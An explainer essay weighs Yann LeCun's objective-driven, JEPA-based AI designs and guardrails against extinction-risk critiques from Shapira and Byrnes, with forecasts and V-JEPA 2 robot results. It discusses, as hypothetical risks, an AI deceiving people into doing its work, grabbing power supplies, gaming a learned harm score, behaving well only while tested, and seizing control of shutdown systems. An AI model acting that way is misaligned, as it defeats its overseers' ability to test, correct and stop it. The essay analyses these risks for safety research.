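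These limits also affect the risk of extinction. An AI that got rid of people would have to run power stations and chip factories without them, or it would soon stop working. Until robots can do that work, a system with any long-term goal has a reason to keep people alive. This is a serious argument against extinction in the next few years, but not against losing control of AI, since an AI could get people to do the physical work by paying, persuading or deceiving them.

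"Human-level" is also an awkward threshold for danger. In a Paris talk that Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* transcribes, LeCun said he dislikes the term "artificial general intelligence" because he thinks human intelligence is quite specialised. If he's right, a machine could be worse than people at many things, like loading a dishwasher, and still outdo them at things that bring power, such as hacking or designing weapons.

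### How soon, by any method

LeCun says that human-level AI will take a different design from language models, in which a world model predicts the results of possible actions, but he doesn't say it is impossible. His forecasts of when it will arrive have varied, but none is so distant that the risk can be dismissed.

| Who | When | Forecast | Are LLMs enough? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LeCun | While at Meta, which he left in November 2025 | Human-level AI possible in 5–10 years | Probably not |
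| LeCun | April 2026 | At best, a convincing path to it within 5 years | No |
| Hassabis | January 2026 | 50% chance within the decade | Not as built today |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | January 2026 | "Nobel-level" research in several fields within 2 years | Yes |

Digital Watch reports that LeCun, while still at Meta, forecast human-level AI in five to ten years, which means by 2035 at the latest. Shapira doubts that anyone will have solved alignment by then, so human-level AI could arrive on LeCun's schedule before anyone knows how to align it.

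LeCun was more cautious at Brown. He said that even in the best case, people would only be convinced by 2031 that they were on a good path, and that it would probably be much harder than they think, as it has been for 70 years. That history is a fair reason to distrust confident forecasts. But even in a field that has usually been too optimistic, progress can be faster than people expect, as many found with AI in mathematics this year.

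The illustrative formula for P(doom) shows how much LeCun's doubts about LLMs would change the risk. Suppose there's a 60% chance that LLMs lead to superintelligence soon and, if they don't, a 50% chance that something else does. Then

*s* = 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8,

the value in the earlier example, which gave a P(doom) of 50%. If LLMs turn out to be a dead end, *s* drops to 0.5 and P(doom) to about 31%. That's a large reduction, but nobody would call a 31% chance of catastrophe overblown. To get down to 1% by this route alone, LeCun would need to show that every method together has less than a 2% chance of producing superintelligence soon.

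LeCun is also trying to make alternatives to LLMs work. Brown University reports that his company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion to develop world models. If he is right about what LLMs lack, his research could bring human-level AI closer.

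## Would objective-driven AI be safe by design?

LeCun wants to replace language models with a machine that can act only on plans that pass its built-in safety checks. He calls this "objective-driven AI" and thinks people could control it in a way they can't control chatbots. The checks would help, but they depend on how well the machine predicts the effects of its plans and measures harm. Nobody has shown how to do both reliably enough for a machine smarter than people.

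### How the design works

LeCun set out the design in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) and has developed it in talks since. It has six modules, which LeCun (2023) listed in slides for a talk at MIT: perception, a world model, a cost module that computes "discomfort", an actor that searches for the best actions, a short-term memory, and a configurator that prepares the others for the task. A robot that has to fetch coffee would work like this:

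1. Perception turns the camera images into a compact description of the kitchen.
2. The actor proposes a series of movements.
3. The world model predicts how the kitchen would change.
4. The cost module scores that prediction on the task (has the coffee arrived?) and on each guardrail (might someone get hurt?).
5. The actor changes the movements and tries again, until it settles on the cheapest plan it can find that satisfies every guardrail.

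According to Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*, every module is differentiable. The system can therefore calculate how a small change in an action would change the cost, and use that to improve a plan step by step instead of guessing.

In mathematical terms, the machine chooses actions *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ to

minimise *C*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ)

subject to *G*ᵢ(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) ≤ *L*ᵢ for every guardrail *i*,

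where *x*ₜ = *W*(*x*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ).

Here *x*₀ is the current state of the world as the machine perceives it, and *W* is the world model, which predicts the next state from the last state and an action. *C* measures how badly the machine does the task, *G*ᵢ is the predicted harm of type *i*, and *L*ᵢ is the most harm of that type that the designers allow.

The 2022 paper combines all the costs into a single number, so a good enough result on the task could make up for some harm. Separate limits are stricter, because no result on the task can make up for breaking one. In both versions the designers hard-wire the basic costs, so the machine can't change them by learning.

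### Why LeCun thinks language models can't work this way

A language model picks each token without predicting what the finished answer will lead to and comparing that with a limit. Companies mostly make these models safer by training them on examples of good behaviour. LeCun told Fridman in 2024 that such training covers only a tiny fraction of the prompts people could write, so someone can always find an odd one that gets around it. An objective-driven machine would check its plan every time it acts, however strange the request.

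The difference is smaller in practice. Developers can have a second model read an answer before the user sees it, or block an agent from running certain commands. They could also have a language model propose ten plans, predict the results of each and discard the dangerous ones, which is roughly LeCun's scheme. LeCun would object that language models predict consequences badly. That is a reason to want a better world model, but developers would still have to work out what the guardrails should be.

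### How well the planners work so far

LeCun's world models use a joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. A system that predicts video pixel by pixel has to guess details like the position of every leaf on a tree. A JEPA instead predicts an abstract description of the scene, which can leave out unpredictable details.

*V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025), which LeCun co-authored, reports the best-documented test on real robots. The team trained a model on more than a million hours of internet video by hiding parts of each clip and having the model predict a description of what was missing. They then used less than 62 hours of robot video to teach a second network how an arm's movements change the camera's view.

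The team tried the system on robot arms in two labs that didn't appear in the training data. A person gave it a picture of the goal. For each action, the planner tried 800 candidates, used the best to generate the next 800, and repeated this for ten rounds. The robot then made one move, looked again and replanned. The table compares the system with Octo, a model that learned by imitating recorded robot movements. Each figure comes from 20 trials.

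| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

These are good results for a robot in an unfamiliar lab, though with 20 trials, the true success rate behind a measured 65% could be anywhere from about 43% to 82%. Planning took 16 seconds per action, compared with four minutes for Cosmos, a rival model that predicts video. Cosmos never succeeded in picking up and placing either object.

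The planner also had a lot of human help. For the pick-and-place tasks, people gave it pictures of the intermediate steps, and the researchers tried camera positions until they found one that worked. Assran and colleagues report that the model's predictions get less accurate the further ahead it predicts, which is the same build-up of errors that LeCun criticizes in language models.

*V-JEPA Policy* (2026), by other researchers, builds robot controllers on the same family of video models. The survey *World Models* (2026) still uses V-JEPA 2 as its example of a JEPA that plans for real robots.

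But the V-JEPA 2 experiments didn't test LeCun's claim about safety, because the planner had no guardrail against harm. It only minimised the difference between the predicted scene and the goal picture. A planner with only this objective would knock over a glass of water if that brought the scene closer to the picture. The researchers limited each movement to about 13 centimetres, but they did this because the model had seen few larger ones.

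### When the prediction is wrong

A guardrail can fail even when it works exactly as written. In an invented example, a robot must fetch coffee as fast as it can, but it may use only plans with a predicted harm of at most 0.01, meaning a 1% chance of hurting someone. It has found two plans.

| Plan | Time | Predicted harm | True harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: cut behind the sofa | 10 seconds | 0.005 | 0.2 |
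| B: walk around the room | 30 seconds | 0 | 0 |

A toddler often plays behind the sofa, but the world model was trained on offices, with no toddlers in the data. Both plans pass the check, so the planner picks A, which is faster. Plan A's true risk is 40 times the predicted risk and 20 times the limit.

Searching harder can make this worse. Suppose one plan in a thousand is like A: fast, dangerous and wrongly rated safe. A planner that looks at *N* random plans will find at least one of them with probability

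1 − 0.999ᴺ.

That is about 1% for 10 plans, 10% for 100 and 63% for 1,000. For the 8,000 candidates that V-JEPA 2's planner tries before each action, it would be more than 99.9%. If the planner finds such a plan, it will tend to choose it, because the plan is fast and appears safe. Decision theorists call a closely related effect the optimizer's curse, in which the option that looks best is often one whose value you have overestimated.

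The result depends on dangerous plans being faster than safe ones. Shortcuts are often fast because they skip a precaution. If danger had nothing to do with speed, a longer search would find safe and dangerous plans in the same proportion as a shorter one, and the risk wouldn't rise.

Engineers could lower the limit to 0.001, which rules out A but not a plan whose danger the model completely fails to predict. If they set the limit too low, the robot can't move at all. They could also train several world models and use the most pessimistic prediction. That helps if the models make different mistakes, but not if none of them was trained on data that includes toddlers.

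### Writing down "do not harm"

The example so far assumes that someone can measure harm. This is fairly realistic for a robot arm, because engineers can measure how hard it presses or how fast it moves near a person. The 2022 paper also suggests a high cost for wielding dangerous tools.

Specifying a guardrail against harm is much harder for a machine that gives advice or runs a company. People disagree about whether it's harmful to tell a patient that a treatment probably won't work, or to put a competitor out of business, and nobody has a formula that gives the right answer in all such cases. Developers could instead train a network on human judgements of harm, but then the guardrail would be a learned model, which can be wrong about situations unlike its examples, just as the world model was wrong about the toddler.

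Even a fixed guardrail depends on the world model's description of the scene. If the world model keeps learning, the meaning of that description can change while the guardrail stays the same. For example, a number that used to track a person's distance may come to track something else. V-JEPA 2 avoids this by freezing the part that interprets video, but that part then can't learn to recognise anything new.

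Shapira doesn't seem to have answered this proposal on Doom Debates, but he has discussed the general problem of loopholes. According to *Explore every episode of the podcast Doom Debates*, his July 2024 debate with Tilek Mamutov, where he raised edge instantiation, also covered the "outcome pump", Yudkowsky's thought experiment about a machine that brings about whatever you specify. In it, your mother is trapped in a burning building, so you ask for her to be far away from it. The building explodes and flings her out. If you also require that she be alive, she might survive with terrible injuries.

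Each added condition is a guardrail in LeCun's sense. The story shows that a short list of conditions leaves gaps, but not that every list does. A machine with a narrow job might need only a few. The broader the job and the stronger the search, the less likely the designers are to have thought of everything.

### Byrnes's critique

The most detailed objection to LeCun's design comes from Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety at the Astera Institute. He made it in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023), not on Doom Debates. Shapira thinks highly of Byrnes. He titled one episode with him "The Man Who Might SOLVE AI Alignment" and had him back in March 2026, according to Play Podcasts.

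Byrnes criticizes the module that holds the hard-wired costs. He quotes everything specific LeCun wrote about it in the 2022 paper, which comes to a few paragraphs. LeCun suggests costs that work like pain, hunger (a low battery) and curiosity. He also suggests social drives, such as enjoying people's company and praise, feeling good when they are happy and disliking their pain.

Byrnes argues that pain, hunger and curiosity would all push the machine away from human control, through instrumental convergence. If it wants a full battery and thinks people might not recharge it, it has a reason to get control of the power supply.

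Leaving those drives out wouldn't be enough, he says. The machine may need curiosity to learn at all, and a useful aim like designing a better solar cell creates the same incentives. Treating the machine well wouldn't be enough either. People with the same selfish drives can make lovely colleagues, but only because they also have kinder ones. A sociopath who is always treated kindly may stop cooperating once it no longer benefits them.

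So the design depends on the social drives, and Byrnes thinks nobody knows how to build them. The paper is vague about the method, so he had to guess at one. Workers would watch video from the robot and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether nearby people are happy or in pain. Engineers would train a network to predict the combined score, then freeze the network and install it as part of the cost module.

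A machine could get an excellent score from this network by strapping people to beds and giving them heroin, so that they thank it endlessly. Byrnes guesses that some failure of this general kind is pretty likely and sees no strong reason to expect otherwise, though he doesn't claim that the machine would certainly do this exact thing.

He also argues, more technically, that two parts of the machine must extrapolate. The frozen network must score scenes unlike any that the workers rated. LeCun's design also includes a "critic", which learns to estimate a plan's future costs and must do so for plans unlike any the machine has tried. In both cases the machine's search works against its designers, because it selects whatever scores unusually well, including anything scored well by mistake. In one of Byrnes's examples, an AI that enjoys films of happy people edits them until strange textures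 cause the network to give enormous scores. This is the same problem as in the coffee example, except that the error is in the measure of harm rather than the prediction.

One possible fix is to penalise plans that are too unfamiliar, much as the V-JEPA 2 team limited the arm's movements. Byrnes sees some promise in this but expects the obvious versions to stop the machine from learning new things or doing research, which are much of the reason for building it.

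One reader defended the design by pointing out that the cost module would receive the world model's abstract description rather than raw video. Byrnes agreed that this might make the scoring more reliable, but people would then have to label descriptions they may not understand. Another reader suggested training separate networks to translate those descriptions into plain text so that people could check them. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* replies to Byrnes and proposes further changes to the design.

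Byrnes's argument about hunger and curiosity is weaker against LeCun's later talks, which emphasize guardrails more than animal-like drives. LeCun could remove drives like hunger without removing the guardrails. The argument about extrapolation still applies, because a learned guardrail would have to work on plans that nobody rated. Byrnes may have guessed the method wrong, but LeCun hasn't published a detailed alternative that would show why.

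Byrnes also gives the design some credit. He told a reader that its separate parts matter for safety because researchers know where the world model and the critic are and what each one does, whereas a language model has no such clear division. He thinks the problem can probably be solved, since some people are kind, and he urges LeCun to work on it. His main complaint is about the order of work, because researchers who finish the rest of the machine first could end up knowing how to build a powerful, selfish AI but not a friendly one.

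### Testing it like a jet engine

LeCun doesn't expect anyone to get the guardrails right on the first try. He told Fridman that jet engines became extraordinarily reliable because engineers spent decades refining them, without any general theory of how to make an engine safe, and he expects AI safety to develop the same way. *Safety Implications of LeCun’s path to machine intelligence* makes a similar comparison with self-driving cars, whose components engineers can understand and debug separately, but which need an enormous amount of testing to show how those components behave together on real roads.

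This works well for the coffee robot. If plan A really hurts someone one time in five, 20 trial runs with a dummy toddler have about a 99% chance of revealing the problem. The engineers can then add toddlers to the training data. Rare failures take longer to find. To be 95% confident that the risk per errand is below 1%, you need about 300 errands without an accident. To be equally confident that it is below one in a million, you need about 3 million.

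The aviation industry learns from its failures because people can see them and those not on board survive. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed and killed 346 people after software meant to stop the nose from rising too far reacted to a faulty sensor. In effect, a guardrail acted on false information about the world. Regulators grounded the aircraft after the second crash, and Boeing rewrote the software.

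The makers of a very capable AI might not get that second chance. If its first serious failure is to take control of the systems people would use to stop it, they won't be able to build an improved version. This is why Shapira prefers the comparison with the James Webb telescope, which had to work the first time.

The failures might also be hard to detect. A jet engine runs the same way whether or not an inspector is watching, but a planner with a good enough world model could predict that its makers will change it if it misbehaves in a test. If its objective depends on what happens after the test, its best plan may be to behave well until the test is over. V-JEPA 2's planner can't do this because it looks only one action ahead, so we can learn little about machines that plan for months from testing today's planners.

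LeCun expects gradual progress, which helps his case here. If machines as clever as cats come first, many mistakes will show up while they still do little harm. The aircraft comparison is therefore a good argument for household robots and for the early stages of his programme. It gets weaker as machines become able to hide failures or do irreversible damage.

### Laws and upbringing

LeCun also compares guardrails to how societies already shape people's behavior. Parents teach children how to behave, and laws penalize adults and companies for some actions. These methods are imperfect, but most people live together peacefully.

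Guardrails would be stronger than laws in one respect. A thief can decide to break the law and risk prison, whereas LeCun's machine couldn't choose a plan that it predicts will break a limit. But laws have safeguards that guardrails lack. Judges can consider a law's purpose when someone finds a loophole, the police can usually overpower someone who breaks it, and most people wouldn't murder anyone even if it were legal. When people are less willing to follow a law's intent, as with taxes, well-paid advisers keep finding new loopholes as governments close old ones.

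Upbringing is an even less reassuring comparison, because most children are born with some capacity for sympathy, and Byrnes says nobody knows how to write that into the cost module. He adds that even the right innate drives might not produce kindness without a human body and a childhood among people, and an AI would have neither.
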